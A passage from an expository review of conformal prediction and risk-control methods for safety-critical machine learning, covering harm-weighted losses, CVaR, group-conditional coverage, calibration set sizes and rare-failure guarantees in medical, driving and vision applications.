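The guarantee also applies to each unsafe situation separately. Luo and colleagues note that this may satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision, but could be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because many alarms could fail together. They report low variance across the Lyft splits as evidence against such joint failures. At ε = 6%, the variance was 0.0014, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points around the 6% target. Much of that spread could come from the small number of unsafe test cases, but it is too large to rule out substantial differences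 between systems.

### What the user still has to supply

These methods can guarantee a limit on missed cancers or missed alarms specifically, and they can count one mistake 100 times as much as another. Learn then Test can enforce a limit on false alarms at the same time. In the earlier example of two perception systems with equal coverage, a harm-weighted loss would distinguish the system that misses pedestrians from the one that does not.

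The user has to supply the measure of harm, though, and seemingly small choices in defining it can matter. Suppose an image contains one polyp of 950 pixels and another of 50, and the system finds the first and misses the second. It has missed 5% of the polyp pixels but half of the polyps. For this reason, Bates and colleagues use a loss that takes the share of pixels missed in each polyp and averages it over the polyps. Even that loss doesn't account for whether a polyp is likely to become cancerous, and measuring that would need a different kind of label. Labels are even harder to obtain for language models, where people have to judge how harmful a piece of text is.

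Someone also has to choose the weights and the tolerable limit. The 10% limit in the polyp experiments has no stated clinical basis, and Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value for δ. The MRI weights of 100 and 0.1 are illustrative. A guarantee can be computed with any numbers, so readers can't tell from the guarantee alone whether the weights are arbitrary or were agreed on by doctors and patients.

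Strict limits can make a system useless. When Yeh and colleagues limited the missed share of polyp pixels to 1%, standard conformal risk control marked as much as 80% of the healthy pixels as polyp. They included the calibration step in training so that the network learned to perform well under the limit. This lowered the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average across three limits, while missed pixels stayed within each limit. The missed-pixel limit does not itself restrict false positives, which still depend on the model's quality.

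The ceiling on the loss may be the hardest number to choose. Bates and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no finite sample can give a useful upper bound on the average of a loss that has no ceiling. An enormous loss could be too rare to appear in the sample but still dominate the average. A finite ceiling makes a guarantee possible, but a high one requires a lot of data. If missing a pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm and the tolerable average is 0.1 per scene, conformal risk control needs at least 9,999 calibration scenes to return a useful threshold, even if the system never misses anything.

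### Rare, extreme losses

A limit on the mean loss does little to constrain how the harm is distributed. Suppose one system misses the outer 10% of every tumour, while another finds nine out of ten tumours completely and misses the other one entirely. Both have a mean loss of 0.1, but with the second system, one patient in ten would go home with an undetected tumour.

One remedy is to limit how often the loss exceeds a value the user considers intolerable. A hospital could require that the system miss more than half of a tumour in at most 1% of scans. The new loss is 1 when the system misses more than half and 0 otherwise, so conformal risk control applies without modification. But a scan where the system misses 51% of the tumour counts the same as one where it misses the whole tumour.

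Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, accounts for the size of the worst losses by averaging the loss over a chosen share of cases, such as the worst 10%. At 10%, CVaR is 0.1 for the system that misses the edges and 1 for the system that misses whole tumours.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the mean, percentiles and CVaR of the loss by estimating its whole distribution. The method sorts the calibration losses and uses them to draw a pessimistic curve, which with probability at least 1−δ does not understate the true loss at any percentile. Users can calculate all of these measures from the same curve, so they can choose which one to use after seeing the data.

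One experiment applied this method to a model that lists the objects in photographs, with a loss that combined missed and spurious objects. Choosing the threshold to minimise the bound on the mean loss gave a bound of 0.088 on the mean and 0.472 on the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. Choosing it to protect the worst cases lowered their bound only to 0.453 and raised the bound on the mean to 0.107. A better choice of threshold could therefore do little for the worst cases.

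Part of the gap reflects uncertainty about the tail. Snell and colleagues' best method guaranteed an average of at most 0.419 in the worst 10%, but the measured value was 0.207. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also finds that this approach tends to overestimate risk and develops an alternative intended to give tighter limits.

Yeh and colleagues extended conformal risk control to CVaR, which the original paper had left as an open problem. To limit the average of the worst share s of cases, they replace each loss L with

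t + max(0, L − t)/s,

where t is a number fixed without using the calibration data. For any t, the mean of this new loss is at least as large as the CVaR, and it still never rises with caution. Applying the usual rule to the new loss therefore limits the CVaR as well.

For losses between 0 and 1, protecting the worst 1% of cases with t = 0 also raises the ceiling on the loss from 1 to 100. Keeping the average loss in those cases below 0.1 then requires at least 999 calibration cases, compared with 9 when bounding the average loss over all cases.

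Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated battery operator that buys and sells electricity. Average losses on the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes stayed within their limits, and training with the limit in place raised average profit by 7% to 23%. The loss in this test was money, which is easy to measure and add up. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) uses a related measure in planning, one that gives more weight to worse losses.

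All of these methods need data on enough bad outcomes. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), which extends tail limits to data that change over time, points out that the events that determine CVaR are the ones observed least often. Luo and colleagues could collect dozens of near misses in traffic, but a disaster that has never happened provides no calibration data, so the bound depends almost entirely on the ceiling the user has assumed.

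## Does an average guarantee protect the cases that matter most?

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 inputs are dangerous, and that a system's prediction sets miss the truth for all 20. If the other 980 sets contain the truth, coverage is 98%. A system with a 90% target could miss another 80 cases and still meet it. In general, when the target is 1 − α, a group that makes up a share p of the inputs can have coverage as low as 1 − α/p, and a group whose share is α or less can have no coverage.

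Real classifiers show milder versions of this. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied split conformal prediction to ImageNet with a 90% target. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but the sets contained the right label for 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs. The method uses one threshold for all classes, which is too low for classes that the model often gets wrong.

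The classes with too little coverage can be the dangerous ones. On a collection of skin photographs, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the overall guarantee held, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

### Why no method can cover every input

The ideal guarantee would be 90% coverage for each patient, given everything the system knows about that patient. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that this is impossible in any useful form without assumptions about the data. The result applies to inputs that almost never recur exactly, such as images or detailed medical records.

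A method that guarantees 1−α coverage for every input, under any data distribution, must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1−α when it predicts a number. When it classifies, it must include each possible label with probability at least 1−α, whatever the input. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a 90% target, its prediction sets would contain at least 900 labels on average.

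The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, a method returns reasonably short intervals for inputs in some region, which we can take to be so small that the labelled data almost certainly contain no case from it. The second world differs only inside this region, where the true answers are scattered over an enormous range. The labelled data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method would return the same short intervals, which would nearly always miss in the second world. A guarantee without assumptions has to hold in both worlds, so the intervals cannot be short in either.

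One compromise is to require 1−α coverage only in groups that make up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to do this is to lower the overall error level to αδ. Then, even if all the misses fell within one group of share δ, its error rate would be at most α. For 90% coverage in every group of 2% or more, the system would need 99.8% coverage overall, which requires at least 499 calibration cases and usually produces very large prediction sets.

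Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better than this. When no two inputs are identical, a list of inputs can define any group of cases, including those whose true answers turned out to be extreme. A guarantee for every sufficiently large group must therefore hold for the most extreme answers, and only very wide intervals reliably contain those.

The theorems leave several options open:

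- A method can guarantee coverage for a limited list of groups that the user names beforehand.
- It can guarantee coverage for each true class, because the theorems concern groups defined by the input.
- It can guarantee more if the user is willing to assume something about the data, for example that the outcomes change smoothly with the inputs.
- A particular system may also have good coverage for nearly everyone, though nobody can guarantee this in advance for all possible data.

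The amount of data limits how long the list of groups can be. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee for every group of patients whose measurements are close to a given patient's. This is feasible with many patients and few measurements for each. But with 500 labelled patients and 1,001 or more measurements for each, a guarantee that assumes only exchangeability is again no better than the crude method.

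### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest compromise is Mondrian conformal prediction. The user divides the cases into categories that don't overlap, such as age bands or true diagnoses, and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. The usual guarantee then holds within each category. When the categories are diagnoses, each diagnosis has its own threshold.

Vovk tested conformal prediction on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. With one threshold for all emails, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With a separate threshold for each class, both rates were about 5.1%.

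Equalizing error rates can increase harm, though. Losing a legitimate email is usually worse than receiving a spam message, and the separate thresholds made losing legitimate email more common. Vovk points out that users can choose a different error level for each category. A hospital could accept a 10% miss rate for concussion but only 1% for a brain haemorrhage. The guarantee then reflects a judgement about harm, but it requires more data on the dangerous class, since a 1% level needs at least 99 haemorrhages.

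Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 calibration cases. If 2% of scans show a haemorrhage, a hospital would have to label about 5,000 scans to find 100 haemorrhages, unless it deliberately sought them out. With only ten calibration cases and a 90% target, there is about an 11% chance that the true coverage for haemorrhages is below 80%.

Even when a guarantee holds for a whole class, coverage can be too low for a group within it. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) studied a classifier for Parkinson's disease and related conditions. For people without these conditions, one version of the system had 90.7% coverage overall but 81.0% among the records with the most missing information. Those records made up 40% of this class and 82% of its misses.

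### Pooling similar classes

With hundreds of classes, there are rarely enough examples to calibrate each one separately. Ding and colleagues therefore pool classes whose nonconformity scores have a similar distribution:

1. Split the calibration set in two.
2. Use the first part to summarise each class by several percentiles of its scores, and group classes with similar percentiles into clusters.
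3. Use the second part to compute one threshold per cluster.
4. Give classes with too few examples to cluster the threshold for all the data combined.

The guarantee applies to each cluster. If the score distributions within a cluster differ by at most ε at any point, each class in it has coverage of at least 1−α−ε.

The table shows results on ImageNet with a 90% target and the simple softmax score. "Gap" is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

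| Calibration images per class | One threshold: gap | Set size | Threshold per class: gap | Set size | Clusters: gap | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 354 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 23.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Clustering gives most of the benefit of separate thresholds with far fewer images. Ding and colleagues recommend it when classes average roughly 20 to 75 examples, and consider separate thresholds a good choice once even the rarest class has about 100.

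Step 4 is the weak point for safety. A rare class gets the same threshold as everything else, with no guarantee of its own, and a rare and deadly diagnosis is the kind of class this would affect. The gap also weights every class equally and penalizes too much coverage as much as too little, so it can be small even when coverage is poor for the few classes that matter most.

### Overlapping groups and families of shifts

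People belong to many groups at once. A patient may be over 65, female and diabetic, and dividing patients into every combination soon leaves too few in each. Gibbs and colleagues developed a method that allows groups to overlap. It starts from the fact that coverage is exactly 1−α for every input if and only if

E[f(X) · (1{Y is in the set} − (1−α))] = 0

for every function f of the input, where 1{…} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Requiring this for all functions is impossible in practice, so the user chooses a smaller family. If f is always 1, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for diabetics and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage among diabetics.

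The threshold then varies with the input. For a list of groups, it is the sum of one adjustment for each group the patient belongs to. The method fits the adjustments to the calibration scores together with a trial score for the new case, and keeps each answer whose score is no higher than the resulting threshold. For n calibration cases and a list of K groups, coverage in each group G satisfies

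1−α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1−α + K/((n+1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a 90% target, a group that makes up 10% of the population has coverage between 90% and 92%. For a group of 2%, the upper limit is 100%, so the formula no longer rules out needlessly large sets. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% in every group.

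The functions can also describe shifts in the population. If f is larger for older patients, the condition guarantees coverage for a future population in which older patients are correspondingly more common, as long as outcomes for a given kind of patient stay the same.

This method needs more computation because it solves an optimisation problem for every new case. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) analyses a version that needs less computation because it fits the threshold function only once. Its coverage in a group G can fall short by an amount that grows roughly with √(K/(n · P(G))), so the possible shortfall is about twice as large for a group that is four times rarer.

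Practical results are mixed. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predictions of Alzheimer's progression. Separate thresholds left 71% of the high-risk subgroups with too little coverage, compared with 44% for ordinary calibration. On one rare subgroup, the interval shrank to a fifth of the pooled width. The method from Gibbs and colleagues did much better, matching the coverage of the study's own remedy. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that that method's prediction sets were significantly larger than optimal, partly because its guarantee is stronger.

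*Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) left group methods out of its main results on cholesterol because the small subgroups made them too variable. With large enough subgroups, the group methods were as stable as the ordinary ones.

All these methods depend on somebody naming the right groups, or at least the right family of functions, so they do not protect a group that nobody has thought of. The calibration data must record who belongs to each group, and for groups defined by the input, this information must also be available for each new case. The method from Gibbs and colleagues can protect patients over 65, but it cannot treat "patients who have a haemorrhage" as a group, because the diagnosis is what the system predicts. Setting a separate threshold for each label can protect those patients.

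### An audit of vision-language models

In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested how far class coverage can fall when conditions change. They studied CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match images with text and can sort images into any classes the user describes in words, with no further training.

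The researchers calibrated each model on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, with a target of 90% coverage. They applied the same thresholds to other collections, including ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes. They repeated this over ten random splits. With so few drawings per class, some classes would have low measured coverage by chance, but the researchers found in a simulation that almost none would measure below 70% if true coverage were 90% in every class.

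With the APS score, overall coverage on the sketches was about 86% for all three models, four points below target. But coverage was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes, and zero for the worst class. This does not contradict the theorem, because sketches and photographs are not exchangeable. It shows that overall coverage can be close to target even when the system always misses some classes.

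Coverage was lowest for the classes of sketches the models most often misidentified. The sets contained the right class 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top guess was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy and coverage on the original photographs barely predicted which classes would fail, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.19.

Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. These are the results for CLIP:

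| Method | Labelled sketches needed? | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Threshold per class, from photographs | No | 87% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered classes, from photographs | No | 83% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT, which adjusts scores using unlabelled sketches | No | 90% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Threshold per class, from sketches | Yes | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

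Conf-OT restored overall coverage almost exactly, but coverage for the worst class stayed at zero. Only labelled sketches raised it much, and even 15 per class (15,000 in total) brought it to only about 53%. A stricter coverage target was no substitute for labelled sketches, since at a 99.9% target CLIP's worst class had 31% coverage and the prediction sets averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels.

The original models date from 2021 to 2023, but larger versions had the same problem. The most accurate one identified 73% of the sketches correctly, yet coverage was still below 70% in 11% of classes. The audit did not measure harm, which is its main limitation. Sharma and Dutta use "safety" to mean adequate coverage in every class, and failing to recognise a sketch does not hurt anyone. They also did not test medical or driving systems.

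### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that letting a system decline to answer often harms vulnerable groups, even though the system is meant to abstain on the cases it handles badly. They tested confidence thresholds on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models tend to rely on misleading clues.

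One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device, and these may be the undiagnosed patients who most need the system.

Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five collections. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were much worse:

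- On celebrity photographs, the group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.
- On the X-rays and two other collections, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- On a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the system answered half the cases, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

The cause is confident error. A threshold removes unconfident answers, which helps only if more of them are wrong than among the answers that remain. A model that relies on a misleading clue is often confidently wrong about people for whom the clue fails, and its few right answers about them may be hesitant. In this made-up example, the system answers only when it is confident:

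| Group | Patients | Accuracy, always answering | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading clue fails | 100 | 40% | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 90% | 700 | 20 | 97% |
| All | 1,000 | 85% | 715 | 60 | 92% |

Overall accuracy rises by seven points, but accuracy for the group that was already worst off falls by 13 points. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad range of symmetric, bell-like distributions of confidence, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if the model is right about at least half the group to begin with and lowers it otherwise. A group whose accuracy rises can still fall further behind the others.

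One remedy is to train the model with group distributionally robust optimisation before adding the abstention threshold. This method minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average loss. With this training, abstention improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets tested, at nearly the rate expected if the system ignored group membership when abstaining. The method needs group labels only during training.

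A developer who knows each new case's group can also run Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm separately for each group. This would limit each group's error rate, but the system might have to abstain on nearly everyone in a group where confident errors are common. Jones and colleagues leave the downsides of abstention, and fairness in who gets an answer, to future work.

### Which groups get a guarantee in practice

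A few researchers have given dangerous cases their own guarantee. Olsson and colleagues did this for cancerous biopsies, and Luo and colleagues did it for unsafe episodes. In both studies, the dangerous group was obvious.

Other studies assess fairness across patient groups without guaranteeing coverage for each group. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* describes intervals with one pooled threshold. Its fairness checks compare groups by age, sex, body mass index and type of procedure, looking at how accurate the predicted probabilities are and how well the model separates outcomes. A model can do well on both measures and still have coverage that differs between groups. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* uses prediction sets to measure how fairly a skin-lesion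 classifier treats different patients, and improves fairness by changing how the model samples its training data.

Reviews of medical AI more generally suggest that even basic comparisons between groups are uncommon. In *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI for antibiotic resistance, only 16% of studies compared performance across subgroups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* covers 87 records specifically about bias. Only 44% gave any measure of uncertainty for their subgroup results, and 8% reported monitoring fairness over time or after deployment.

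Researchers therefore rarely seem to choose groups by how much harm a miss would do. More often they use demographic categories, which matter for fairness but don't indicate how bad an error would be, or they treat each class in a dataset as a group and set the same error level for all of them. In 2012 Vovk described setting a stricter level for the category where errors do more harm. Existing theory already covers this, but researchers would need enough labelled examples of the dangerous cases, and someone would have to decide how much stricter the level should be.

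## Does the guarantee hold for one deployed system and for rare harms?

Marginal coverage averages over possible calibration sets, but a deployed system has only one. Its users depend on calibration-conditional coverage, the rate at which that system's prediction sets contain the truth. With a small calibration set, this rate can be well below the target.

For split conformal prediction, the spread depends only on n, the number of calibration cases, and the error level α. Replace each calibration score with the share of future cases whose true answers would score no higher. If the cases are independent draws and no two scores are equal, these shares behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, so the system's coverage is the k-th smallest of the random numbers. This quantity follows a Beta distribution:

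calibration-conditional coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

The average coverage is k/(n+1), as in the proof of the marginal guarantee. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, k is 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten uniform random numbers are below 0.85, which happens with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. About one in five such systems would therefore miss the truth more than 15% of the time, although the average coverage is 90.9%.

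Kladny and colleagues observed almost exactly this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They trained a model on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue, in nine tissue types, and calibrated it many times on small separate samples. With ten calibration images, 19% of the systems had coverage below 85%. The problem had largely disappeared at 200 images. These are the theoretical figures for a 90% target:

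| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Coverage that 95% of systems exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 20% | 74% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11% | 83% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | less than 0.001% | 88% |

Kladny and colleagues argue that the standard theorem in effect assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of predictions, which they consider infeasible in a clinic. They worry that doctors will hear that the guarantee holds for any sample size and conclude that sample size doesn't matter.

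### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

A developer can allow for bad luck by using a stricter threshold. Vovk's 2012 paper contains the necessary result. The developer chooses a failure probability δ as well as α, and takes the smallest k for which

Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1−α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, where the sum runs from j = 0 to n−k.

With probability at least 1−δ, the resulting system has coverage of at least 1−α. High-probability risk control gives the same form of guarantee.

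For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a developer with 100 calibration cases would use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. Average coverage rises to 95%, so the prediction sets are larger than the marginal guarantee requires. With 1,000 cases, the developer would use the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, and average coverage would be only 91.5%. More calibration data therefore reduces how much larger the prediction sets must be to reach the same confidence.

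Kladny and colleagues consider calibration-conditional guarantees informative only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic at a 90% coverage target, where 29 calibration cases are enough for 95% confidence and, with a few hundred, the prediction sets need to be only modestly larger. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) raises the same concern about safety-critical uses, where a single model has to perform well, and proposes a modified guarantee meant to stay informative when data are scarce.

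Duchi proves in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that, with high probability, the shortfall in coverage is at most roughly proportional to √(α(1−α)/n), the spread that Cherian calculated, so the bound shrinks as the number of calibration cases, n, grows. Duchi also proves that no method of this kind can improve on that rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. With 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, an older bound allowed a shortfall of 3.9 percentage points at any error level α, while Duchi's allows 2.8 points at α = 10% and 1.3 points at α = 1%. Duchi notes that full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every guess, cannot offer this kind of guarantee.

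A smaller shortfall in percentage points can still be a larger one relative to the target. With 1,000 calibration cases, the exact Beta distribution gives these limits, which 95% of systems stay within:

- for a target of 10%, a true miss rate of up to 11.6%
- for a target of 1%, up to about 1.6%
- for a target of 0.1%, up to 0.3%, or three times the target

Keeping the relative error constant requires n to grow in proportion to 1/α.

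### How many cases a rare failure requires

A useful threshold at error level α also requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, so stricter levels need more data. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) observes that regulators often require very high coverage for high-impact events, but calibration sets tend to be small because developers can't also use the same data to train the model.

If the developer wants 95% confidence that one deployed system meets its coverage target of 1−α, the minimum calibration set is about three times as large. Even a threshold set at the highest of n calibration scores gives coverage below 1−α with probability (1−α)ⁿ, which must be at most 5%.

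| Permitted miss rate | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | about 3 million |

At these minimum sizes, the worst-fitting calibration case alone sets the threshold. If that case is mislabelled, the prediction sets may be much larger than they need to be. A developer who wants a guarantee of one in 1,000 therefore needs labels with an error rate below one in 1,000, or far more data.

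Only unsafe cases count towards the sample needed to limit the missed-alarm rate. If one case in 10,000 is unsafe, a developer would have to check about 10 million cases from ordinary use to find 999 unsafe ones. Deliberately collecting dangerous cases helps, as Luo and colleagues did for their warning systems, but the guarantee still applies to the average across systems rather than to each one. Their 30 unsafe episodes were enough to meet a 5% target on average, yet a single system calibrated on 30 episodes has a 0.95³⁰ chance, or about 21%, of missing more than 5% of unsafe cases. A developer would need 59 episodes to be 95% confident that a single system meets the target.

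Some statisticians try to get around the minimum by extrapolating. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a method by Pasche and colleagues that fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the tail of a distribution, to the calibration scores. The fitted curve gives a threshold beyond the highest score in the data, which makes finite intervals possible at very strict levels. But coverage is guaranteed only under certain assumptions and in the limit of large samples, so the method gives up the two features that set conformal prediction apart. The data also contain few or no cases that could reveal a bad extrapolation.

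### Safety-grade levels on ImageNet

Even with enough data, the prediction sets may be too large to use. In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) tested leading image classifiers on ImageNet and concluded that conformal prediction could not provide the strong guarantees that safety-critical applications need, such as those that safety integrity levels express.

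Seferis and colleagues connect this result to top-k accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the k labels the model ranks as most likely. Conformal methods for classification usually add labels in the model's order of likelihood, so sets of at most k labels can't contain the true label more often than the top k labels do. To get 99.9% coverage from sets of at most five labels, the model would need a top-5 accuracy of at least 99.9%. Calibration can't change the model's ranking, so a model with lower top-5 accuracy would need larger sets.

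Set sizes grow quickly even at much looser levels. In the ImageNet results of *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023), raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% increased the average RAPS set from 2.1 labels to 4.4 for ResNet-152 and from 4.4 to 11.8 for the weaker ResNet-18.

Better models produce smaller prediction sets but need just as much calibration data. Even if a developer used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for calibration, the strictest average guarantee with a useful threshold would be one miss in 50,001. ImageNet is a hard test, since many of its 1,000 classes look alike. A system that only has to separate a few distinct categories could reach high coverage with small sets.

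### A prediction set is not a failure rate

Safety engineers often need to know a finished system's failure rate. For a robot with a neural-network controller, they might simulate N runs from random starting points, record whether each run was safe, and use the results to put an upper bound on b, the probability that a new run will be unsafe. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that three 2024 papers, by Lin and Bansal, by Chilakamarri and colleagues, and by Vincent and colleagues, misused conformal prediction to find such a bound. All three relied on Vovk's calibration-conditional theorem.

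Coppola and Mazo illustrate the problem using an example with just two simulated runs. The nonconformity score is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, and the procedure's error level is at least two-thirds. The prediction set for the next run is "safe or unsafe" if both runs were unsafe, and just "safe" otherwise. For any number E chosen in advance, the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least E², the prediction set has coverage of at least 1−E.

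Take E = 0.9, so that coverage should be at least 10% with probability at least 81%. Suppose that the robot is in fact terrible and 95% of its runs are unsafe:

| The two simulated runs | Probability | Prediction set | Coverage of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 90.25% | safe or unsafe | 100% |
| At least one safe | 9.75% | safe | 5% |

The theorem holds, because coverage is at least 10% in 90.25% of cases, but only because the procedure usually returns the set that rules nothing out. If the engineers get the set "safe" and conclude that at most 90% of runs are unsafe, they are wrong every time. The theorem describes how often the whole procedure produces a set with adequate coverage, and does not estimate b from the runs the engineers observed.

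A binomial confidence interval does estimate b. Its upper limit comes from the same binomial calculation as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, with unsafe runs in place of wrong answers. With one unsafe run out of two, the engineers could say with 95% confidence only that b is at most 97.5%. With five unsafe runs out of 10,000, the upper limit is about 0.105%. The interval uses the observed number of failures, whereas the levels in Vovk's theorem must be fixed before seeing the data. Coppola and Mazo fault Lin and Bansal for choosing them afterwards.

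The objection concerns the three papers' reasoning and does not by itself show that their failure rates are wrong. Suppose the engineers fix E in advance, certify that b is at most E only when the set is "safe", and otherwise claim nothing. In the example, they would issue a false certificate 9.75% of the time, which is within the theorem's 19% limit. This rule is an ordinary binomial test, and repeating it for every possible E gives the upper limit above. Under this rule, the conformal and binomial calculations agree, although Coppola and Mazo reject Vincent and colleagues' claim that the conformal method reduces to the standard binomial interval for yes-or-no outcomes. Using the binomial interval directly is simpler and avoids the misreading.

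Simulation can provide enough runs to reach the sample sizes that rare failures require, but the limit then applies to failures in the simulator.

### Choosing the set size first

If prediction sets grow too large, developers can fix their size and accept whatever coverage that allows. In the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2026, Gauthier gives the example of a doctor whose system returns 15 possible diseases at 99% coverage but perhaps five at 98%. If the doctor can arrange only three examinations, a set of three with an accurate estimate of its reliability may be more useful than either larger set.

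Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't permit this, because α has to be fixed before anyone looks at the new case. Lowering the target until the set is small enough would invalidate the guarantee. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, replace the usual ranking of scores with an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1. Theirs is

e = (score of the answer) / (average of that score and the n calibration scores).

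For the true answer, exchangeability makes the average of e exactly 1. A non-negative quantity that averages 1 is 1/α or more with probability at most α, so the set of answers with e below 1/α has coverage of at least 1−α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that with e-values, even when α depends on the data, the ratio of the actual miss probability to the chosen α is at most 1 on average.

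Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration scores that add up to 49.5, and its doctors want at most two diagnoses for each patient. For a new X-ray, "normal" has a score of 0.2, "pneumonia" 2 and "tuberculosis" 4. The e-values are about 0.4, 3.9 and 7.5. To keep tuberculosis out of the set, the system has to use α = 1/7.5, or about 13%. The guarantee concerns the average α over many patients, so 13% is not this patient's risk of a wrong set. The method estimates that average by treating each calibration case in turn as if it were new.

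Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 91.1% of the test images correctly. They tried sets of at most one, two and three labels with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 calibration images, and ran each combination 200 times. Measured coverage always exceeded the theoretical average guarantee. The estimate of that guarantee was close and improved with more data.

The simple inequality behind this method tends to understate coverage, and the main guarantee relies on an approximation that is accurate only if the chosen α doesn't vary too much. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that there is a much simpler option for sets of a constant size. The developer can count how often the true label is among the top few in the calibration set and put a standard confidence bound on that rate. E-values become useful when the size limit varies with the data, for example to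 allow longer lists for unusual patients. Gauthier and colleagues also describe a softer version that limits the average set size, which could help a hospital match the number of tests to its laboratory's capacity.

These methods measure how reliable a prediction set of practical size is, so a hospital can reject the system if its reliability is too low. They do not make rare misses less frequent. A size limit alone also treats all labels alike. In the example, the system dropped tuberculosis because it was the least likely diagnosis, regardless of how much harm missing it would cause.

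### Bounding the time until an unsafe response

Rare failures take a different form in language models. Because a model samples each response at random, the same prompt can produce thousands of harmless responses and then a harmful one. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) try to predict how many responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one.

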